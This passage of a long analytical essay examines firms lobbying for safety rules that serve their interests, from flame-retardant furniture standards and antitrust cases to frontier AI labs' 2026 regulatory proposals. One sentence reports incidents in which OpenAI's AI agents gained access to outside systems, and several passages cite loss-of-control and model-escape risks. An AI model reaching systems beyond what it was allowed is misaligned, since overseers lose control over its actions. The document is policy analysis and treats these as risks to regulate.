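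States later began to require cigarettes that were less likely to start fires, and the tobacco companies no longer had a reason to care about furniture flammability. By then Sparber was working for chemical makers. In 2007 he emailed executives at two of them, Chemtura and Albemarle, about getting furniture stores classified as "hazardous occupancies", a label usually reserved for places that handle materials like gasoline. He hoped this would frighten furniture companies into supporting strict flammability standards.

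The chemical makers also had a front group, an industry organisation that presents itself as independent. Citizens for Fire Safety described itself as a coalition of fire professionals, doctors, community activists and industry leaders. According to its lobbying records, it had three members: Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, the world's largest makers of flame retardants. It took in about $17 million between 2008 and 2010, almost all from its members, and spent most of its money on lobbying and politics.

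The group's star witness was David Heimbach, a retired burn surgeon and former president of the American Burn Association. In 2011 he told California lawmakers about a seven-week-old girl who had died after a candle set fire to a pillow without flame retardants. He had told similar stories about a nine-week-old in California and a six-week-old in Alaska. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, Roe searched 16 years of medical examiner records in the county where Heimbach had worked and found no death like the ones he described.

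Heimbach said that the stories were all about one baby and that his testimony was anecdotal, "because I wasn't under oath". He later said through his lawyer that he had changed details to protect the patient's privacy. That might explain why he changed the age, but not why he changed the cause of the fire. The candle mattered because TB 117 tested foam with a candle-like flame.

### Did the chemicals work?

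TB 117 tested bare foam, although the foam in furniture is covered in fabric. Burning fabric produces flames much larger than a candle's, and these overwhelm the treated foam. Federal scientists lit two upholstered chairs, one with a flame retardant in the foam and one without, and flames engulfed both within four minutes. The CPSC concluded that the standard gave no meaningful protection.

For years the industry cited a government study from the 1980s in which flame retardants gave people 15 times as long to escape a fire. Its lead author, Vytenis Babrauskas, told Callahan and colleagues that the companies had "grossly distorted" his work. His team had tested objects containing far more of the chemicals than household products do. The industry's trade group replied that it had said only that retardants "can provide" such an increase. That is true, but buyers could not tell from it how much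 extra time a treated sofa would give them.

The makers also had newer evidence. In a press release from the Citizens for Fire Safety Institute, the scientist Gordon Nelson said that about 25 tests at a Texas laboratory had shown that TB 117 foam resisted ignition, burned more slowly and gave people more time to escape. He contrasted these with the two tests the Tribune had cited.

That answer is weak because the tests did not isolate the effect of the chemicals. The laboratory had burned 79 pieces of furniture to help arson investigators, and Callahan and colleagues found only seven comparisons in which the usual kind of treated foam was the only variable. In four of them, the fire spread faster in the treated foam. Treated foam generally burned less severely at the fire's peak, but most of the untreated foam was twice as dense and so had more material to burn.

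Matthew Blais, who oversaw the tests, claimed in a separate paper that they showed a substantial benefit. His main example was a chair whose result his colleagues had excluded as an outlier. Blais replied that later tests showed it was not an outlier. Seven comparisons can't prove that the chemicals were useless, but the companies had sold them under this rule for 37 years and should have had better evidence that they worked.

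A Chemtura executive told the Senate that furniture fires had fallen sharply since 1980, as the use of flame retardants grew. Government experts attributed much of the decline to smoke detectors and to fewer people smoking.

### Toxicity and the new standard

TB 117 wasted money and also exposed people to harmful chemicals. Some of these chemicals escape from furniture and settle in house dust, and toddlers, who play on the floor, generally have much higher levels in their bodies than their parents.

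One flame retardant, penta, turned up in breast milk around the world, and its makers withdrew it after researchers linked it to developmental problems in children. In 2003 the EPA promised that its replacement, Firemaster 550, wouldn't build up in people or wildlife, but later admitted it was wrong. High doses of Firemaster 550 lowered the birth weight of rats and deformed their bones. Its maker, Chemtura, said it had found no harm at the levels expected in the environment.

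Manufacturers also used chlorinated tris, which they had removed from children's pyjamas in the 1970s because of a link to cancer. CPSC researchers estimated in 2006 that tris in furniture would expose children in their first two years to seven times the cancer risk that most regulators consider acceptable. The industry pointed to a 2008 European assessment that found no such concern for consumers.

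The evidence of harm at household exposure levels was less settled than the evidence that the foam didn't protect people. But because the rule had so little benefit, even a modest risk was enough to make TB 117 a bad rule.

In June 2012, a month after the Tribune's main articles, Governor Jerry Brown called for a new standard. The version California adopted in 2013 replaced a test using a candle-like flame with a smouldering test, which is closer to how most furniture fires start and which manufacturers can pass without adding chemicals. Chemtura sued in 2014, arguing that the state wasn't allowed to drop the open-flame test, and a California court ruled against the company. The objection had some basis, since some fires do start with candles, but the old test had done little about those fires.

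The 2013 standard let furniture makers keep using flame retardants if they wanted to, so the chemical companies could still sell them but no longer had a guaranteed market. Furniture makers' trade groups supported the change.

### Steel conduit and a packed meeting

Chemical makers used TB 117 to sell their product. A safety rule can also keep a competitor's product off the market. The best record of how this happens comes from a lawsuit over electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls and floors.

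The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law with little or no change, and many insurers, inspectors and contractors reject products that the code does not allow. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, and nearly all conduit was steel. Indian Head had begun to sell plastic conduit, which it claimed was more flexible, cheaper to install and less likely to cause short circuits. It asked the association to approve plastic conduit in the 1981 code, and an expert panel agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority vote at the association's annual meeting.

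*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in the case, describes what happened next. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, planned with other steel companies and sales agents to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal. Together they recruited 230 people, 155 of them through Allied, including the wife of a sales director. They spent over $100,000 on membership fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke about the proposal, and few had the documents needed to follow the discussion.

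Plastic lost the vote by 394 to 390. It would have won by 390 to 389 if five of the recruits had stayed home. The steel companies had paid a little over $430 per recruit.

Indian Head sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in lost profits, which the law triples to $11.4 million. The award covered only the damage from the code's own influence on the market. It didn't cover sales that Indian Head lost because governments had adopted the code as law, although Allied itself said this adoption caused most of the effect on competition.

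Scientists had some reason to fear that plastic conduit might burn and give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and the jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. But the steel companies voted to keep plastic conduit out of buildings of every height. The association approved it for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. A height limit in 1981 would have addressed the concern about high-rises while letting Indian Head sell its conduit for shorter buildings.

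The home sprinkler campaign also paid for voters to attend a meeting, but most of them were fire officials with no product to sell.

### A letter about boilers

McDonnell & Miller did not need a vote to exclude a rival. For decades it had dominated the American market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, to keep the boiler from overheating or exploding. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

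The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the boiler code, which 46 states had adopted. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant section. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), another U.S. Supreme Court decision, describes how James and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay satisfied the code, and worded it to get a negative answer.

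An ASME employee forwarded the letter to Hardin, who chaired the subcommittee and had helped write the letter. Hardin treated his reply as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. His reply, sent on ASME stationery, warned that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller instructed its salesmen to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

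The reasoning was wrong, because a device with a delay is safe if it is installed high enough to stop the fuel before the water reaches the danger point. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME conceded in June 1972 that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but customers stayed wary. An internal ASME investigation found that everyone had behaved properly. James's part in writing the letter came out only in 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel then sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

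Two other defendants settled, and the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable because customers had relied on the society's reputation and only the society could put proper safeguards in place. Justice Powell dissented, arguing that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one dishonest answer could now cripple a nonprofit organisation that had gained nothing from it. That's a serious risk, but ASME had let one volunteer from industry speak in its name without anyone checking what he wrote.

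### What the law allows

Both cases involved private organisations, which mattered because American antitrust law mostly leaves companies free to lobby the government, even for laws that will hurt their competitors. This protection is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965.

In *Noerr*, railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws against heavy trucks, in a conflict much like the one behind the truck weight limits Stigler studied. The Court protected the campaign even though its main purpose was to harm the truckers and some of its methods were deceptive. The Court reasoned that governments need to hear from the people a law will affect, and that people have a right to ask for laws that suit them. If a legislature then restricts competition, it reasoned, the restriction is the government's act, not the lobbyist's.

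The protection has limits, several of which the Supreme Court discussed in *Allied Tube*. It doesn't cover a "sham", in which a company has no real interest in what the government decides and uses the process itself to harm competitors. Competitors who agree on a price can't escape liability by saying they meant to propose it to a regulator. Some boycotts are also unprotected. *What Encompasses Petitioning?* gives the example of trial lawyers in Washington, D.C., who boycotted the city's government to get higher rates. The Court also said it had never suggested that bribery deserved protection.

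Deception in a publicity campaign is generally immune from antitrust liability, but deception of a court or an agency may not be. The FTC relied on this distinction in its case against Unocal, and the boundary is still disputed. In a brief about Merck's mumps vaccine, the American Antitrust Institute (2025) argued that courts need clarity on whether this immunity covers fraudulent misrepresentations, which it said serve no useful social purpose.

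Allied argued that packing the meeting was a way of lobbying, since so many governments copied the code. The Court admitted that this argument had "some force" and called the case a close one, but it ruled against Allied seven to two. No government had given the association any official authority, and many of its members had a financial interest in restricting competition. Allied had also brought in the voters and so made the decision itself, rather than merely trying to persuade an independent decision-maker.

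The ruling applies where a party with an economic interest exercises decision-making power in a private association of market participants. It doesn't stop a company from presenting accurate evidence to such a body and arguing hard for its position. Allied had complied with the association's rules, but compliance isn't a defence if those rules let interested members bias the outcome.

Justice White, in dissent, thought Allied had an even stronger claim to immunity than the railroads. He objected that people who helped write safety codes would now face antitrust suits. Oddly, under the majority's position, Allied could have asked every state legislature to ban plastic conduit, even using misleading advertisements, and Indian Head could not have won antitrust damages for it.

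The same immunity would probably have protected most of what Citizens for Fire Safety did. Heimbach's remark about not being under oath is relevant because the Court had suggested in *Allied Tube* that sworn lies to a legislative committee might not get the same protection as ordinary political deception. Antitrust law therefore offers little help against a misleading campaign for a safety mandate, so legislators and journalists have to catch it.

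### Age checks by app stores

In a current dispute over who should check that children have permission to use apps, Meta, which owns Instagram, wants app stores to do it. Apple and Google run the two main app stores. Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification* quotes a Bloomberg report that Meta helps fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups that campaigns for laws requiring app stores to do these checks and wrote the model for those laws. Bloomberg cited three unnamed people familiar with the funding.

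Unlike the other companies described so far, Meta would gain by moving the job of checking ages to somebody else. It doesn't sell age checks, and it isn't counting on doing them more cheaply than a rival. State attorneys general had suggested that Meta itself check children's ages by asking for photos of their student IDs. An opinion article in Deseret News (2025) complains that the bill makes other companies build and pay for the checks while Meta "faces zero accountability" for its own products. The writer contrasts the bill with laws in Utah and Idaho that made pornography sites verify their visitors' ages themselves.

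Meta has responded publicly that parents would rather approve downloads in one place than deal with each app separately. Fortune (2023) reported that 79 percent of parents in a survey Meta commissioned wanted to approve their children's downloads. A company's own poll is weak evidence, but the argument is reasonable because one check could serve many apps. Fortune also noted that Apple and Google already offered parental controls, though parents had to approve each app. A check at the app store also would not stop a child from opening Instagram in a web browser.

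Utah passed the first of these laws in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. Under the laws as passed, the main duties would begin in Texas in January 2026, in Utah in May and in Louisiana in July. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025 on free-speech grounds, and the state appealed. Congress was considering a national version at the time. The record of a December hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) lists letters of support from Concerned Women for America and a police union, along with polling from the Digital Childhood Alliance. The groups that wrote letters may well be motivated only by concern for children, regardless of who funds the polling.

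### Warning signs

Concealment is the most obvious sign. The chemical makers lobbied through a group called Citizens for Fire Safety, the cigarette makers paid a man the fire marshals thought was a volunteer, and James kept quiet about the letter he had helped write. If Bloomberg's report is right, Meta's support for the Digital Childhood Alliance is another example, although Meta has also campaigned for the policy under its own name.

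The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2011) considers it ethical and even valuable for people with a stake in a standard to help write it, provided that the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests and acts in good faith. People with a stake often know the most about the product.

Sponsors with a weak case also tend to avoid scrutiny. The steel companies' recruits voted without speaking, and Hardin kept his reply from his own subcommittee. The chemical industry showed lawmakers Blais's paper before any independent scientists had reviewed it for publication.

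The most useful sign of misuse is a rule that doesn't fit the danger its supporters describe, because one can check the fit without knowing their motives. TB 117 tested bare foam with a small flame, although most furniture fires began with a cigarette on fabric. In the letter, Hardin condemned a time delay without asking where the device sat on the boiler. The steel companies could cite fears about fires in tall buildings, but those fears didn't justify keeping plastic conduit out of a two-storey house.

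## What have AI companies asked governments to require?

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly ask for procedures when they ask for safety laws. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, want the law to make developers test their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results and let outsiders check them. Neither company's main proposals name a safety technique that it owns, whereas SawStop's critics accused it of seeking a mandate for its own technology. Some of the AI companies' requests would, however, create customers for AI products.

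### Licensing, SB 1047 and SB 53

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and revoke the license of any developer that broke its safety rules. Congress did not take up the idea.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with the risks from such models. Anthropic asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before a model had done any harm, and then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

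In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom later signed. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it gives the state no power to block a model.

Anthropic already did much of what SB 53 requires. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a similar national disclosure standard. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had such policies, but thought companies might become less willing to disclose as their models grew more powerful. That is a good reason for a law, but we would also expect a firm that already carries the burden of disclosure to want its rivals to keep carrying it.

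CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found the same pattern in other states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

Disclosure laws also work only if companies publish the documents they really use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another as its real policy.

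### The proposals of June 2026

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, and Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later. In an essay released with the framework, quoted in Quartz (2026), Amodei wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI". The two companies wanted much the same reports but differed on what the government could do with them.

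| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers, with no numerical threshold | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Risks to assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; AI that speeds up its own development | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research that worsens the other three |
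| Disclosure | Safety framework, transparency reports, serious incidents | Safety framework, a report with each major model, a risk report every six months, serious incidents within 15 days |
| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit, periodic technical assessments, federal evaluation before release | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review of the company's risk report |
| Power to stop a model | None for the federal evaluator | Several options, including a ban on releasing further models |
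| State laws on the same risks | Federal law replaces them | Federal law may replace some, if it is at least as strong as the framework |

OpenAI's proposal would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate each of the most capable models before its public release. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI asks Congress to fund CAISI properly before the requirement begins, but if Congress later cut the budget, the evaluations could stop even though the law was still in force.

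The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that OpenAI described preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, in far more detail than the methods and institutions that would make the federal system work.

Anthropic put more thought into who does the checking. Under its proposal, evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer, would see the unredacted risk report, and could publish their disagreements with it. The company also warned about "evaluator shopping", in which a developer hires whichever evaluator will be most lenient. One remedy it suggested is to have an agency rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

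The framework lists enforcement powers that legislators could give an agency. The agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Violations would include a missing report, insufficient access for an evaluator, and a finding of significant catastrophic risk. Legislators could limit the agency by requiring it to go to court, or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk.

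Anthropic and OpenAI would both spare small developers. Anthropic proposes spending and revenue thresholds, while OpenAI wants the burden to fall on a small group of well-funded labs. Their proposals are therefore less like the fixed-cost rules that keep newcomers out of a market, at least until a newcomer grows large enough for the law to cover it.

### California's laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI also backed four California bills, after a series of incidents in which its AI agents gained access to outside systems. OpenAI admitted that it had not previously supported some of the bills, and said it changed its mind because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

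Newsom signed two of the four bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day OpenAI publicly endorsed them. The legislature had already passed both, so the endorsement is better evidence of the company's position than of its influence.

Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for designating independent organisations that can evaluate AI risks, but does not require any developer to hire one. The article says AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and record-keeping, and that from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. The two laws impose few compulsory audits themselves, but they prepare for more.

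The governor had not yet signed or vetoed the other two bills. SB 1119 would require child-safety audits of companion chatbots. AB 1864 would require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which Anthropic had also recommended in June. Screening might prevent an attack planned with the help of AI, but the DNA companies would pay for it, not the AI labs.

OpenAI also wanted governments to define conditions that would justify slowing or stopping development of a system that nobody could adequately safeguard. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, describes the September request as including "pre-deployment evaluation gates". That sounds stricter than the June blueprint, but such gates can only stop a model if someone other than the developer can enforce them, and OpenAI had not endorsed a particular federal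 bill that would settle whether anyone could.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

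Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would examine the labs periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework. Much of the bill matches the framework, including the court requirement, which was one of the framework's options. But several of the bill's reported terms are weaker than the framework's.

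Anthropic's draft takes its thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people from SB 53, a California law that uses them to define the catastrophic risks companies must assess and disclose. The draft uses them to decide when the government may intervene. A high threshold is more defensible in a disclosure law, where it only spares companies from reporting small risks. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not use the law to block a model that seems likely to kill 40 people.

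The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers, because it would be hard to convince a judge that an unreleased model is about to cause a disaster. Evidence would often emerge only after release, when somebody may already have copied the model or used it to plan an attack. In the June framework, by contrast, Anthropic defined a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", and an agency could also act if a developer had skipped its evaluations.

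The draft is also looser on payment and would let labs pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. In June, Anthropic had suggested pooled funding to keep evaluators independent. A flat fee removes the incentive to approve one particular report, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client.

The clause against action by other agencies is obviously connected to Anthropic's own experience. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export-control restrictions cut off access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June, two days after it published the framework, and that the company restored access on 1 July. The draft seems written to make such an order much harder to repeat. There are also good public reasons for having one regulator, a defined procedure and a judge,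 but as Yandle would point out, this is the wording that a company in Anthropic's position would care about.

Mother Jones objected that the draft would do nothing about AI-powered fraud or smaller disasters. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

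### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks later, Amodei went further than the draft. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed five elements for a federal law. He had argued in September that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep pace. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the details:

1. Developers would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as when they released it. They would also report serious incidents.
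2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national-security risks. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors have.
4. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.
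5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. If each model helps to build a better one, and each round goes faster than the last, people may have little time to notice a problem. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

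Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, each built with the help of the one before. A 90-day wait would allow about four. Labs could still use older models for research during the wait, so it would slow the loop without stopping it. The rule would also need a definition of "much more capable", or a company could avoid it by making many small improvements.

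Anthropic said it would try its own wait of only 14 days, which would allow about 26 generations a year. Amodei conceded that this was far shorter than the wait he wanted the law to require. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. That delay probably weakened its competitive position because, as Amodei noted, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He called these measures experiments, so Anthropic remains free to drop them.

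The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Labs could raise the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

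The limit sounds more drastic than anything in Amodei's essay, but it would be voluntary. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI relies on standards agreed among companies and gives governments no specific role. The essay also does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Neither company gave a value for its thresholds.

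### Chip export controls

Both companies also want the United States to restrict chip exports. OpenAI asked in June for stronger export controls and an end to loopholes. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's September essay backed limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. In November he added limits on China's remote use of data centres and supported three bills, which thezvi lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

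Export controls are the clearest case of the labs asking for a rule that would hurt others. Chipmakers lose sales, and Chinese developers lose access to the hardware they need to compete. American labs lose nothing directly and might find chips easier to buy.

The policy is also connected to the labs' argument for slowing down. Amodei believes American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so he wants to preserve that lead while American labs take more time over safety. His argument is coherent, whether or not one accepts the aim, but it involves asking for competitors abroad to be held back as well as for restraint at home.

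### State laws and liability

Anthropic has changed its position on preemption more than once. In 2025, Congress considered banning state AI regulation for ten years. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company was lobbying against the proposed ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would accept a federal law that preempted state rules, on two conditions. The law would have to be at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework, and it could override state rules only on the functions it covered, such as testing for catastrophic risks and licensing evaluators.

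The October draft appears to meet the second condition but not the first. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are close to the functions Anthropic had named in June. But a law that let the government act only against imminent disasters would be weaker than the framework's strongest option, under which a missing evaluation could be enough to stop a company's next release.

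In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". The words "primarily" and "most" allow some preemption, so he did not flatly contradict the draft. But the draft, as reported, would stop states from going further on disclosure, audits and incident reports, which are central to three of his five principles. California could not, for example, require risk reports more often than Congress did. If Anthropic meant what Amodei wrote, it should have changed the preemption clause in its draft. Bullock, who had called the draft reasonable in October, argued after the essay that the company was lobbying for minimal oversight regardless of what its chief executive published.

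OpenAI has been more consistent. It says it will support state bills on frontier risks until Congress passes a federal law, and it wants that law to replace state laws on the same risks.

Anthropic's position on liability has been steadier than its position on state laws. In June it said that complying with a federal safety law should not give a company immunity from lawsuits or a presumption that it had behaved properly. Amodei repeated the point in November and added that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The October draft is not known to conflict with this position, since press accounts of it mention no shield against lawsuits. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", a position that leaves room for narrower ones.

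### Opposition and political spending

Some people who ask for safety rules also fund campaigns against them. Brockman, who signed OpenAI's November essay, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws. He, Andreessen Horowitz and other investors launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a law much like SB 53. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but a legislator who reads the essay has good reason to ask which laws he would support.

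Meta set up its own political committees to help state candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

Anthropic's lobbying has grown quickly from a small base. In 2024 it reported spending $720,000 on federal lobbying, compared with $1.76 million for OpenAI and about $24 million for Meta. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It also spent at least $90,000 in California over a year to promote policies that favour data centres. Because such spending has little to do with safety, a lab's total lobbying spending is a poor measure of how hard it is pushing for a safety mandate.

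The labs have also accepted weaker arrangements when governments offered them. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* notes that the accord does not mention government oversight. It also quotes Altman calling for a "lighter touch regulatory stance" in a Politico interview, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's request for mandatory national rules.

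### Does any proposal name a sponsor's technology?

Most of the duties in the two companies' June proposals resemble performance standards or reporting rules. Neither proposal would require developers to use a particular method of training, monitoring or testing a model. Anthropic's would let each developer write its own safety framework and then require the developer to follow it.

OpenAI's proposed metric for capability thresholds comes closer to favouring its own technology. The metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, with lower scores being better. The formula is not proprietary, but the score depends on the text used for the test. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs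 and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

If governments adopted OpenAI's test, the company would know better than its rivals how close a new model was to the limit. Publishing the text of the test and having someone else run it would remove most of that advantage. Amodei, who runs OpenAI's main competitor, welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability, so his company does not seem to think the metric was designed to put it at a disadvantage.

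Some requests would benefit the labs as suppliers. Anthropic asks governments, in its framework, to set binding deadlines for power companies, water utilities and other critical operators to install security patches, and to fund AI tools that write the patches. OpenAI wants public investment in AI-enabled cyber defence. Both companies sell models that can do this work, which puts them in much the same position as the airbag makers, though neither names a product and utilities do need to patch faster if AI is helping attackers find weaknesses. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, which would favour labs that already have their models evaluated, including OpenAI.

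The laws closest to an AI technology mandate cover content provenance, or where an image, video or sound recording came from. A developer can attach this information to the file as metadata or hide a signal, called a watermark, in the content itself. California's SB 942, signed in 2024, requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form.

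Companies that helped develop provenance technology have supported legislation to require it. In 2024 OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe backed AB 3211, a California bill that would have required provenance data but never got a final vote. All three belong to the coalition behind C2PA, a technical standard for attaching a signed history to a file. California's SB 942 requires disclosures consistent with "widely accepted industry standards", which gives an established standard an advantage, though the law does not name C2PA.

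That advantage is worth much less than SawStop's patents would have been, because anyone may use C2PA without paying a royalty. A company that owns a watermarking system could gain more. Metadata disappears when somebody takes a screenshot, so a law that required marks to survive copying would push developers towards watermarks. Google developed one of the best-known watermarking systems, SynthID, but neither California nor the European Union requires SynthID. Anthropic also asks for wider adoption of content provenance standards in its framework, in a single line about cybersecurity, without naming a standard.

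## Would an AI lab gain from making its own safety methods compulsory?

A frontier lab has a safety advantage if it can reach a given level of safety sooner or more cheaply than its rivals. A law requiring that level from everyone could then bring the lab more customers, higher prices or a longer lead. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, accused Anthropic of wanting such a law for that reason. Anthropic says its proposals would burden large labs, including itself, and spare small ones.

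AI labs are in a weaker position to gain from a safety mandate than SawStop was, because rivals can copy or rebuild most of what makes a model safe. But a mandate can still help a lab that already pays for safety, and it could shut out developers who publish their models for anyone to use.

### What a safety advantage consists of

| Part of the advantage | Can rivals copy it? | Can a rule specify it? | Cost |
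|---|---|---|---|
| Published training methods | Yes, with skill and computing power | Yes, though the method may soon be out of date | Mostly fixed for each model |
| Proprietary safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests | They can build their own | More easily as a result than as a product | Fixed to build, then a cost for every request |
| Security against theft of the model | Yes, slowly and at great expense | Yes, as a list of controls | Mostly fixed |
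| Trained staff and procedures | They can hire the staff and adopt the procedures | The procedures, but not good judgement | Mostly fixed |

Published methods give a lab the least exclusivity. In 2022, for example, Anthropic's researchers described how to train a model on feedback from another AI model instead of from people. A law requiring every developer to use this method would give Anthropic little advantage, since its rivals can already read how it works.

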